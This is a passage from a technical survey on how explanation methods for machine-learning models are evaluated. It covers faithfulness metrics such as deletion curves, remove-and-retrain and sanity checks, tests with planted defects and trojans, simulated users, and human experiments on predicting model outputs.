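They think experiments with people cannot solve this problem. An expert may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern that is new to science, or accept a false one because it sounds familiar. They think measuring joint performance on a task doesn't help either, because people's biases affect the result. Their worst case is a method that consistently highlights a suppressor variable. Scientists could start to believe that the suppressor carries information about the disease,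 and then read each new explanation as confirmation.

Haufe and colleagues propose a six-step process. Researchers would find out what information users need, translate that into formal requirements, design a method, analyse it mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and only then improve qualities such as robustness. Their example of a formal requirement is that only features statistically associated with the target count as important.

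The process begins with what users need, so it does not put correctness before use. That rule suits biologists looking for causes of a disease but not engineers deciding which inputs to delete, so the job alone determines which definition is right. Haufe and colleagues also admit that nobody can formally prove that a formal definition captures what users wanted, and they recommend seeking consensus among experts from different fields. An experiment on the task is another way to check. If a method meets the definition perfectly and the biologists still pursue the wrong genes, either the definition is wrong or they are misreading the explanation.

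Their argument is harder to answer when no task result is available. It may take years to find out whether a newly highlighted gene affects a disease, and until then nobody can score the scientists' decisions. Researchers can use formal criteria and simulated data to show beforehand that a method highlights suppressors. An experiment that finds no benefit also doesn't explain why, whereas a mathematical analysis can identify a specific fault.

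### Should foundations come before more tests?

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) criticize the field more broadly in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method, 56% as reporting a test of faithfulness, 11% as containing a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve, and 11% as including a study with users. They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate.

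Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, but its users named 16 different techniques. Respondents most often chose a method because it was easy to implement, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Still, about three quarters found explanations moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

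This challenges the practice of testing methods on one task at a time. If a heatmap helps doctors in one hospital and fails in another, and nobody has defined what the heatmap should show, the two results don't support a general conclusion. Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that deep learning also progressed by trial and error, with theory following later. They argue that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in the accuracy of its predictions, which kept improving, whereas research on explanations has no such measure.

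Success on tasks could be that measure, and their own proposal relies on it. In what they call task-grounded objective evaluation, researchers would hypothesize that a property such as stability or sparsity helps people do a particular job, and then test that hypothesis. For instance, they might compute a faithfulness score for ten methods and measure how many faults engineers find with each. If engineers find more faults with the higher-scoring methods, researchers can use the score in place of further experiments on finding faults. They would still need to test it separately before using it to choose explanations for loan applicants.

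The disagreement is mostly about order and emphasis. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not want researchers to stop developing methods, and they agree that experiments should measure performance rather than whether users find explanations satisfying. They also say that faithfulness is usually necessary but seldom sufficient. An explanation that an applicant would need to be younger may describe the model perfectly and still be useless. They accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a person only wants to know whether to rely on a particular answer.

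### When a false explanation works

If we judge an explanation only by its results, a false one that produces good results should count as good. Lipton warned early on that methods designed to satisfy people could produce plausible but misleading explanations, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" to explain decisions that reflected race or gender.

*How do I fool you?* (2019) tested explanations of a model on 41 experts in the field where it would be used. The experts found the model untrustworthy when they could see how it worked, but two of the explanations persuaded people to trust it. Trust seemed to depend mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender, so leaving them out was enough to gain it.

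An experiment that counted trust as success would have ranked the misleading explanations first. Experiments should instead score the decision, treating approval of a bad model as an error as serious as rejection of a good one. The misleading explanations fail by that standard because they led experts to approve a model they would otherwise have rejected. Someone who prefers to judge explanations by faithfulness can reply that the researchers could score the decision only because they already knew what was wrong with the model. This is a real limit, since the experiment requires a known right answer and people then use the method on problems that don't have one yet.

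So it matters whether a result carries over to new conditions. The random heatmap passed a fairly scored test of accuracy, but probably by making people follow a model that happened to be right 87% of the time. A hotel website that adopted it would lose the benefit without warning if the writers of fake reviews changed their style and the model's accuracy collapsed. The real heatmap at least depends on the model's weights, so a reader who saw it shade irrelevant words might become suspicious.

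Valerie Chen and her co-authors deal with this problem by keeping claims narrow. If a method reveals that a model relies on people to detect tennis rackets, it has passed that test, but whether it can reveal reliance on rarely seen objects needs a separate test. This is safe, but every new combination of task, model and user could require its own experiment. Knowing why an explanation worked would reduce the number of experiments, because researchers could then predict which changes matter. An explanation that worked by showing people what the model relies on might also help with a less accurate model, while one that worked by encouraging agreement should do harm. An experiment with deliberately unreliable predictions could test this.

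## Tests without people: planted answers and simulated users

An experiment with people can compare only a few explanation methods at a time, so most tests of attributions run entirely on a computer. Some score an attribution by how the model's output changes when features are removed. Others use a model that researchers have built so that they know the correct attribution in advance.

### Deletion and insertion curves

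*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the most common automatic scores for image attributions. A deletion curve plots the model's confidence in its original answer as the image's pixels are removed in order of attribution, highest first. If the attribution is good, the confidence falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve plots the confidence as pixels are restored in the same order to a blank or blurred image, so a larger area is better. *RISE* calls these scores "causal metrics" and argues that they are fairer than human judgement, since people cannot see what drove the model's decision.

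Deleting pixels intervenes on the model's input, but the output may change because the image is unfamiliar and not because information is missing, as Sundararajan and colleagues noted. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. A network that classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly fell to 0.5% accuracy when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

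*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp heat maps do better on deletion and spread-out ones do better on insertion. The paper, whose own method does best on deletion, recommends deletion because the first few steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts from a black one.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to deal with the strange inputs. They compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The further its accuracy falls below the original network's, the better the attribution. They tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting.

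Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than removing pixels at random or using an edge filter that ignores the model. Two methods did much better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over those copies.

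Retraining changes what the test measures, because the new network need not use the same features as the old one. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and ranked the 12 uninformative ones as most important. When they deleted features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone, which they took as correct evidence that the ranking was bad. But the features share a common source of noise, so the original model can use the 12 as suppressor variables, which cancel noise in the other four. The quick drop without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model needed the 12, even though they carry no information about the label, as the ROAR result showed.

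*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) uses information theory to make the criticism. The retrained network's accuracy depends on how much information about the label survives in the modified images, which is a property of the data. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) describes an alternative that avoids training a second model. Researchers include damaged inputs in the original training, so that inputs with later deletions resemble those the model was trained on.

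*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) found another reason why ROAR rates attribution methods poorly. Suppose that visible wings raise a network's internal score for "hawk" by 1 and for "eagle" by 3. If the two classes start out level, the probability of "hawk" falls from 50% to about 12%. The wings therefore get a negative attribution for "hawk", and ROAR, which removes the highest scores first, leaves the wings in the image. The new network can then learn to recognise hawks by their wings. This fits the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, whose scores are never negative. It can't be the whole explanation, because Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the scores of the other methods made them only slightly better than random.

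Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels, removing the rest, and then retraining only the network's final layer, which leaves most of the model being explained unchanged. They also run the reverse test, removing the pixels with the largest scores of either sign. The table shows the area between the two accuracy curves, which is near zero for an uninformative attribution.

| Method | Small network, handwritten digits | ResNet50, photographs | SwinT, photographs |
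|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.0 | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.5 | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | not tested | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated Gradients does well on the first two networks and fails on SwinT, a transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that contributions may cancel along the straight path from the baseline. For the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, the two variables are equal all along the path, so both scores are zero, although changing either variable alone would raise the output.

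Cai and colleagues defend their test partly on the grounds that it ranks Integrated Gradients highest on the smaller networks, as theory predicts. This is weak support, since the test is supposed to check the theory. The test also sets removed pixels to the baseline value that Integrated Gradients uses, which may give that method an advantage. When Hooker and colleagues kept the top pixels and retrained the whole network, the methods all scored about the same.

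| Score | A good attribution makes | What one has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Confidence fall quickly | The model reacts to missing information and not to the damage itself |
| Insertion | Confidence rise quickly | The same, starting even further from a real image |
| Remove and retrain | A new model's accuracy fall | The new model needs the same features as the old one |
| Keep and adjust the last layer | Accuracy hold up | The frozen layers still work on damaged images |

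### Randomising the model

A weaker requirement is that an attribution depend on the model, because a heat map that hardly changes when the model changes cannot help anyone find the model's faults. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heat maps with those of a normally trained network.

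Plain gradients passed both checks, and Guided Backprop failed. Its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The ranking of its signed scores changed completely as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the heat map, so a viewer could have mistaken it for an explanation of a working model.

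Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that some of these failures come from the choice of images. If a picture contains a single digit on a black background, even a random network responds mostly to the digit, so the maps for the trained and random networks should look alike. They designed tasks in which the correct map differs from what a random network would produce. In one, the network sees two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. Guided Backprop passed the sanity check on these tasks and highlighted the correct object.

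Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise gets nearly the best possible score. The checks often compare maps $A$ and $B$ by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure that is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. It includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of random numbers have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero and the method passes. Gradients of large networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they do well. Binder and colleagues add that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar. If the early layers ignore a patch of lake, no later layer can respond to it, whatever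 its weights.

They also found that Guided Backprop beats plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on an occlusion test, which blurs parts of the image. Occlusion has the same weakness as other deletion scores, so this result doesn't show that Guided Backprop is better. But two popular tests ranked the same methods in opposite orders, and there is no independent reason to trust either test.

Researchers still use the check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the check's shortcomings and reports that maps from the SplitLRP method barely change when the last three layers are randomised. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), whether one map passes depends on the similarity measure. The cosine similarity before and after randomisation is 0.963, which looks like a failure, but the overlap between the top tenths of the two maps is 0.109, about what chance would give, which looks like a pass. Sarpong and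 Commey conclude that an attribution must pass these checks to count as an explanation, but may pass them and still be useless for a task.

### Models with a known formula

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, avoid damaged inputs and random weights by explaining models whose formulas they know. Each model is a sum of terms, for instance

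$$F(x) = x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1 x_4) + \frac{x_4}{x_1},$$

so the contribution of every term to a prediction is exact. When terms share features, as they do here, the comparison is between the total of the attributions and the total of the terms. It therefore cannot show whether a method divides the credit correctly between $x_1$ and $x_4$.

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas and trained additive models on real data. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when the explanation is proportional to the truth and 1 when the two are unrelated. On a credit dataset, SHAP's error was 0.003 for an additive model built from smooth curves, and LIME's was 0.949. For an additive neural network, SHAP's error was 0.001 and LIME's was 0.193. SHAP was the most accurate method on every real dataset, but all the methods became less accurate as the formulas included more features and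 interactions.

SHAP has a built-in advantage in this test. In a model without interactions, its exact values are each feature's contribution minus that feature's average contribution, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the averages back before comparing. The result shows that the software estimates these contributions well for simple models, but not that contributions are what a user needs to know.

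### Planting a defect

A test closer to an engineer's job is to train a model with a known fault and see whether an attribution reveals it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed all the birds in a training set against sky and all the dogs against bamboo forest. The resulting network correctly classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned the spurious feature.

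They compared the heat maps of 15 methods with an ideal map that highlights only the background. The structural similarity was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods, but only 0.06 for SmoothGrad-Squared and 0.08 for VarGrad, the two that did best under ROAR. Those two scored highest, at 0.89 and 0.98, on a second comparison, which weights the ideal map by the method's own attributions for the background alone. The second comparison is lenient because each method's attributions help determine the map it is scored against.

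The methods did worse at revealing mislabelled training data. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, and the heat maps for those images looked much like the maps from a network trained with the correct labels (similarities of 0.73 to 0.99). They also asked 54 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend various models for sale. The median rating for the model that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. People rejected models with mislabelled data or random weights more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

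The researchers in these tests knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) study the case where the engineer does not know. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images in three datasets. They counted a model as faulty if adding the feature to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

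The table shows how closely the heat maps for tagged images resembled a map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

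Every method highlighted the tag both when the model relied on it and when it did not, so testing only the model that relied on the tag would have made the methods look successful. On the dog pictures, the gradient highlighted the tag slightly more for the normal model than for the one that relied on it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned little about whether the model used it. It is easy to tell the two models apart by adding the tag to other images and checking whether the prediction changes, because the researchers defined the models by this difference.

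If the engineer doesn't suspect the tag, they may look only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps for such images from faulty and normal models and concluded that the methods give no reliable warning. Their numbers are hard to interpret. For hand X-rays, three of the four methods had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which are weak by the paper's rule of thumb. This means the maps did differ, but two normal networks can also produce different maps, so a difference alone doesn't show that a model is faulty.

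On this problem, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations often do contain substantial information about a model's reliance on an unknown spurious feature, but that people often cannot see it. That fits the second part of the 2022 study, in which Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate models for deployment. Among those who had not been told about possible spurious features, the median rating of a faulty model was 3 out of 5 with any of three kinds of explanation and 4 without one. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who had been told, the median was below 3 only in the group that saw scores for named concepts, such as the tag, instead of a heat map.

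Casper and co-authors (2023) used trojans, planted rules that make a network give a particular answer whenever a trigger appears in the image. For 16 attribution methods, they computed the average difference between each heat map and a map of the trigger. Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but all except one, a simple method from 2013, almost always did worse than a blank map.

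When the trigger is small, a method can lose to a blank map on this measure and still show the trigger clearly. Suppose the trigger covers 4% of the image. A blank map has an average error of 0.04. A map that scores the trigger 1 and everything else 0.05 has an error of $0.96 \times 0.05 = 0.048$, although anyone looking at it would find the trigger at once. The edge detector is the more informative baseline here.

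Planted defects can also show whether an automatic score for explanations is reliable. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes automatic tests of faithfulness and applies them to a model with a planted spurious feature. The method that scored highest on the tests was also the most promising for finding the defect. This evidence comes from a single model, but other automatic scores need evidence of the same kind. For example, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scores heat maps by whether they fall on the labelled object and finds that larger networks do not consistently do better. A faithful map of the network that relied on sky and bamboo would score badly, because it would highlight those instead of the object.

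### Simulated users

A heat map that resembles the right answer may still not help with a task. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Valerie Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) therefore replace the participant in an experiment with an algorithm called an agent. For each of three tasks, they first write down exactly what a participant would see, such as an applicant's details and the SHAP values, along with the correct answer. They then train the agent on many such examples and test it on new ones. They don't tell the agent how to use the explanation, so its accuracy estimates how much information the display contains about the answer.

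1. Forward simulation. The agent sees a person's census data, with or without an explanation, and predicts the model's output.
2. Counterfactual reasoning. The agent also sees the output, and judges whether it would rise if one particular feature increased.
3. Finding a data bug. The agent sees the predictions and explanations for a set of people and judges whether the training data were faulty. The fault is that the age of 10% of high earners is missing and the average age of 38 stands in for it.

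For the second and third tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 people online per task, 20 for each type of display. Everyone answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. The human results for the first task come from an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the agent with the most data and then for people. A GAM (generalised additive model) adds up one curve per feature, so the curves serve as the explanation.

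| Display | Forward simulation | Counterfactual reasoning | Data bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 100 / 82 | 100 / 69 | 76 / 48 |
| SHAP | not compared | 65 / 41 | 100 / 67 |
| GAM | not compared | 64 / 46 | 100 / 64 |
| Anchors | 94 / 76 | not tested | not tested |
| No explanation | 89 / 71 | 60 / 49 | 67 / 41 |

LIME was best for the second task and SHAP and GAM were best for the third, so no method was best on every task. The way the researchers generated the data explains LIME's success. The part of the output that depends on the feature in question is $-(x_2 - c)^2$ or its opposite, with a different centre $c$ for each question. If this part is $-(x_2 - 12)^2$ and $x_2$ is spread evenly between 7 and 17, the output is rising at $x_2 = 11$ and falling at $x_2 = 13$. The feature's contribution is −1 at both points and its average is −8.3, so its SHAP value is +7.3 at both. LIME instead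 approximates the slope, whose sign is the answer to the question.

SHAP was by far the more accurate method when Carmichael and Scheirer measured contributions, but it was nearly useless here. A high score for faithfulness to one property of a model doesn't predict how well a method will do on a task that depends on a different property.

Wherever one display gave the agent a large advantage, it gave people one too, but the agent was much more accurate than they were. With LIME on the counterfactual task, the agent was right 93% of the time after only four examples, whereas people averaged 69% after 15. Some participants learned to use the scores and others never did. The agent's results cannot show how many people will learn, because the agent has no trouble with charts and no prior belief about what a positive score means.

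The method is therefore more useful for ruling out displays than for approving them. If an agent does no better with an explanation than without it, an experiment with people is probably a waste of money. But even a negative result depends on the design of the test. The agent detected the data bug 63% of the time when given SHAP values for a single person, and every time when given values for 1,000 people. Chen and colleagues used that result to plan their human experiment, in which participants saw scatter plots of 1,000 cases. A different type of agent might also find information that the first one missed.

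LIME scored 100% on forward simulation because its feature scores nearly reveal the answer. They come from a linear model that approximates the output for the same case the user has to predict. An agent or a person can therefore predict the output by adding up the scores, without learning anything about how the model being explained treats other cases.

### Student models

One way to prevent this is to take the explanation away before the test. Pruthi and co-authors (2020) train a student model to imitate a teacher model on sentiment analysis and question answering. The student sees the teacher's explanations during training but not when it has to predict the teacher's answers to new questions. The explanations' value is how much more accurate this student is than one trained without them. Encoding the answer in a method's scores doesn't increase that value, because the student doesn't have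 the scores during the test.

This test measures whether explanations help a machine learn from examples, and people may learn differently. Chen and colleagues point out that when Pruthi and co-authors also ran an experiment with people, the results differed significantly from those of the student models. Chen and colleagues attribute the better match in their own work to giving the agent the same information the participants had.

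### Using attributions to improve a model

Attributions can also be used to improve the model itself, a task that needs no reader. In one approach, someone marks the parts of each image that should not matter, and the training penalises the network for giving them high attributions. If accuracy then improves on new data, that alone does not show that the network now relies on the right parts of the image.

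But a penalty can also help by discouraging a network from memorising its training data, whichever regions are marked. Shrestha and co-authors (2020) tested this in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*, on models that answer questions about pictures. When they replaced the regions that people had marked as relevant with random ones, accuracy improved about as much as it had with the original regions. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano and co-authors (2021) trained networks to ignore everything outside regions outlined by experts. This helped the networks on new kinds of data, but the improvement did not correspond closely to how far the attributions had moved into those regions.

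Another approach leaves the model unchanged and puts the attributions in its prompt. In *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, Krishna and co-authors (2023) compute attributions with a small language model and give the highest-scoring words to a larger one as hints in worked examples. They report accuracy gains of about 10 to 25% on a range of tasks. A control like Shrestha's would fill the hints with words picked at random from the same examples. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would be due to the format of the prompt rather than the attributions.

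## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model

Researchers often use forward simulation to test whether people can use the information in an explanation. If someone has understood a lender's model, for example, they should be able to predict which of the next ten applicants it will refuse.

### From the training phase to the test phase

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online to test whether explanations help people predict a model. A participant first studies five photographs, each with the model's answer and a heat map of the pixels that mattered. The participant then predicts how the model will classify seven new photographs, shown without heat maps. Each participant does this three times, with new examples each time. Participants can look back at the current five examples during the test, so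 they don't have to rely on memory.

A control group sees the same photographs and model answers but no heat maps. This group is necessary because people learn a lot from examples alone. In one task, people without heat maps predicted 70% of the model's answers after five examples and 79% after fifteen. Colin and colleagues therefore divide the accuracy of people who had heat maps by that of the control group, and combine the three sessions into one score. A score of 1 means the heat maps made no difference.

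Another group gets a placebo, a heatmap that marks the eye-catching parts of the photograph regardless of the model. The placebo scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on the three tasks. Unlike Lai and Tan's random heatmap, it could not improve scores by making people accept the model's answer, because participants don't see that answer during the test phase.

Colin and colleagues hide the heat maps during the test because an explanation can reveal the answer, as LIME's scores did for the simulated users. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict a classifier's decisions from five features. They then fitted a model of human reasoning to the answers to infer each person's strategy. When the screen showed signed bars, everyone except those who appeared to be guessing added up the bars. Simulated participants who used this strategy did as well after one training example as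 after thirteen, so they did not need to learn anything about the classifier.

Without the bars, only 32% to 65% of participants, depending on the dataset, still tried to estimate and add up the contributions. The others went back to watching a few features, as people who had never seen an explanation did. Even so, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that, without explanations, people who had trained with them generally predicted better than people who had never had any. A test with the bars visible would have exaggerated how much people had learned from the explanations.

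People can also predict a model's outputs well by ignoring the model and giving the true answer. If a model is right 83% of the time, this strategy predicts 83% of its outputs. Researchers can prevent this by choosing test cases so that the model is wrong on half of them.

### Film reviews and census data

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) combined these precautions to compare five kinds of explanation. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars.

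In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, the model's prediction and an edited version of the case, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

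The table shows how much students' accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The prototype method shows a typical case that resembles the input, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that changes the prediction. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
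|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on census data (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Even if no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 would be expected to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. But the margins of error range from about 8 to 13 points, so the experiment may have missed useful improvements from the other methods.

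Colin and colleagues object that every student answered first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for part of any gain. This makes LIME's result less certain and the small gains elsewhere more discouraging, since practice should have raised those too.

In one example, the model rated a film review containing the word "bittersweet" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model rated it negative. The anchor for the original review was a rule that reviews containing "bittersweet" are very likely to be rated positive. The word is therefore nearly sufficient for a positive rating, but the rule doesn't show what happens without it, which is what the students needed to know. Students gave 13 answers to this question after seeing the various explanations, and only 7 were right.

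Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that explanations with higher ratings led to more correct answers. The combined explanation was among the best rated on both datasets but produced no clear improvement on either.

Counterfactual tests are closer to the problem of a refused applicant, who wants to know how the model would treat a changed application. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) comes closer still by having people choose a change to one attribute that would alter the prediction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to language models, comparing feature attributions put into words with the models' own written rationales.

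### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of heat map on three tasks, with about 30 people for each combination.

- Husky or wolf: the model relies on the background, such as snow or grass, and the heat maps should reveal this bias.
- Leaf family: the model separates two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart by shape, and the heat maps should reveal what it looks at.
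- Kit fox or red fox: the model often confuses the two species, and the heat maps should help people understand its mistakes.

The table gives the scores, with an asterisk where people with heat maps did significantly better than people without them. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of a network to highlight coarse regions of the image. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes.

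| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaf family | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Heat maps helped most with the biased model. After fifteen examples, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. The plain gradient tied for worst on this task but tied for best on the leaf task. Colin and colleagues suggest that its speckled maps suit fine details such as leaf veins but make a large area like a snowy background hard to recognise. Grad-CAM's maps have the opposite problem of making fine details hard to recognise.

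On the fox task, no method helped. Colin and colleagues found no sign in the deletion scores that the maps for foxes were less faithful, which could have explained this result. Across all three tasks, deletion scores poorly predicted which maps helped people, and some of the least useful maps had the best scores. Insertion scores and a third measure of faithfulness were no better at predicting this. These results are better evidence against relying on the scores than against the value of faithfulness, because each task has only six methods to compare and deletion scores have problems of their own.

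They prefer another explanation, that a heat map shows which regions affect the model's output but not which features of those regions matter. Highlighting an ear doesn't help much if both kinds of fox have ears and the model responds to a subtle difference in their shape. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heat maps generally helped less when the regions were more alike. They suggest that heat maps stop being useful above a certain level of similarity. However, Integrated Gradients helped people on the leaf task even though its highlighted regions had a similarity of 0.411, slightly higher than for any method on the fox task.

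*CRAFT* (2022) gives a further reason for doubt. It repeats the three tasks with concept-based explanations, which show examples of the visual patterns the model responds to and so supply some of the information missing from heat maps. These explanations beat every heat map on the wolf and leaf tasks, but they didn't help on the fox task either. Fifteen examples may be too few for anyone to learn how the model in that task makes its mistakes.

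### Varying only the correctness of the explanation

Heat maps from different methods differ in sharpness and complexity as well as in faithfulness, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating explanations whose correctness they could set. They randomly assigned 200 people to heat maps that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct.

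Each participant saw curves of 200 points. Each curve was a random walk with a peak or a valley added to a 30-point stretch, and a simulated AI labelled peaks as class A and valleys as class B. The random walk had similar bumps of its own, so people needed the heat map to find the stretch that mattered. Baer and colleagues reduced the heat map's correctness by sliding the highlighted region sideways. At 70% correctness, about 21 of the 30 relevant points were still highlighted.

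Participants predicted the AI's label for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without it. The heat map stayed visible during the test, but it did not reveal the answer because it showed only where to look, not whether the curve had a peak or a valley there. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the heat map | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
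|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than with fully correct heat maps. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better at 85%. Baer and colleagues found no further drop from 70% to 55% and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

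They interpret this as a threshold, somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which explanations stop working. A steady decline would produce much the same results. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and people shown 70% correct heat maps already scored close to that, so their accuracy had little room to fall further. The estimated drops for the first two steps, 6.6 and 8.1 points, are also about equal. Either way, improving a method's correctness from 55% to 70% may not help its users.

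Individual scores varied widely. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the labels, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. So lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the heat maps.

Some people predicted the AI well but could not describe its rule correctly. Of the 23 people who scored at least 80% with correct heat maps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else, such as a trend, and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, which is hard for an abstract curve. Others may have learned to associate certain highlighted shapes with a label, without forming a general idea of what the AI was doing.

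Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. With 55% correct heat maps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did little better than guessing. Their ratings were related to their accuracy only when the heat maps were fully correct.

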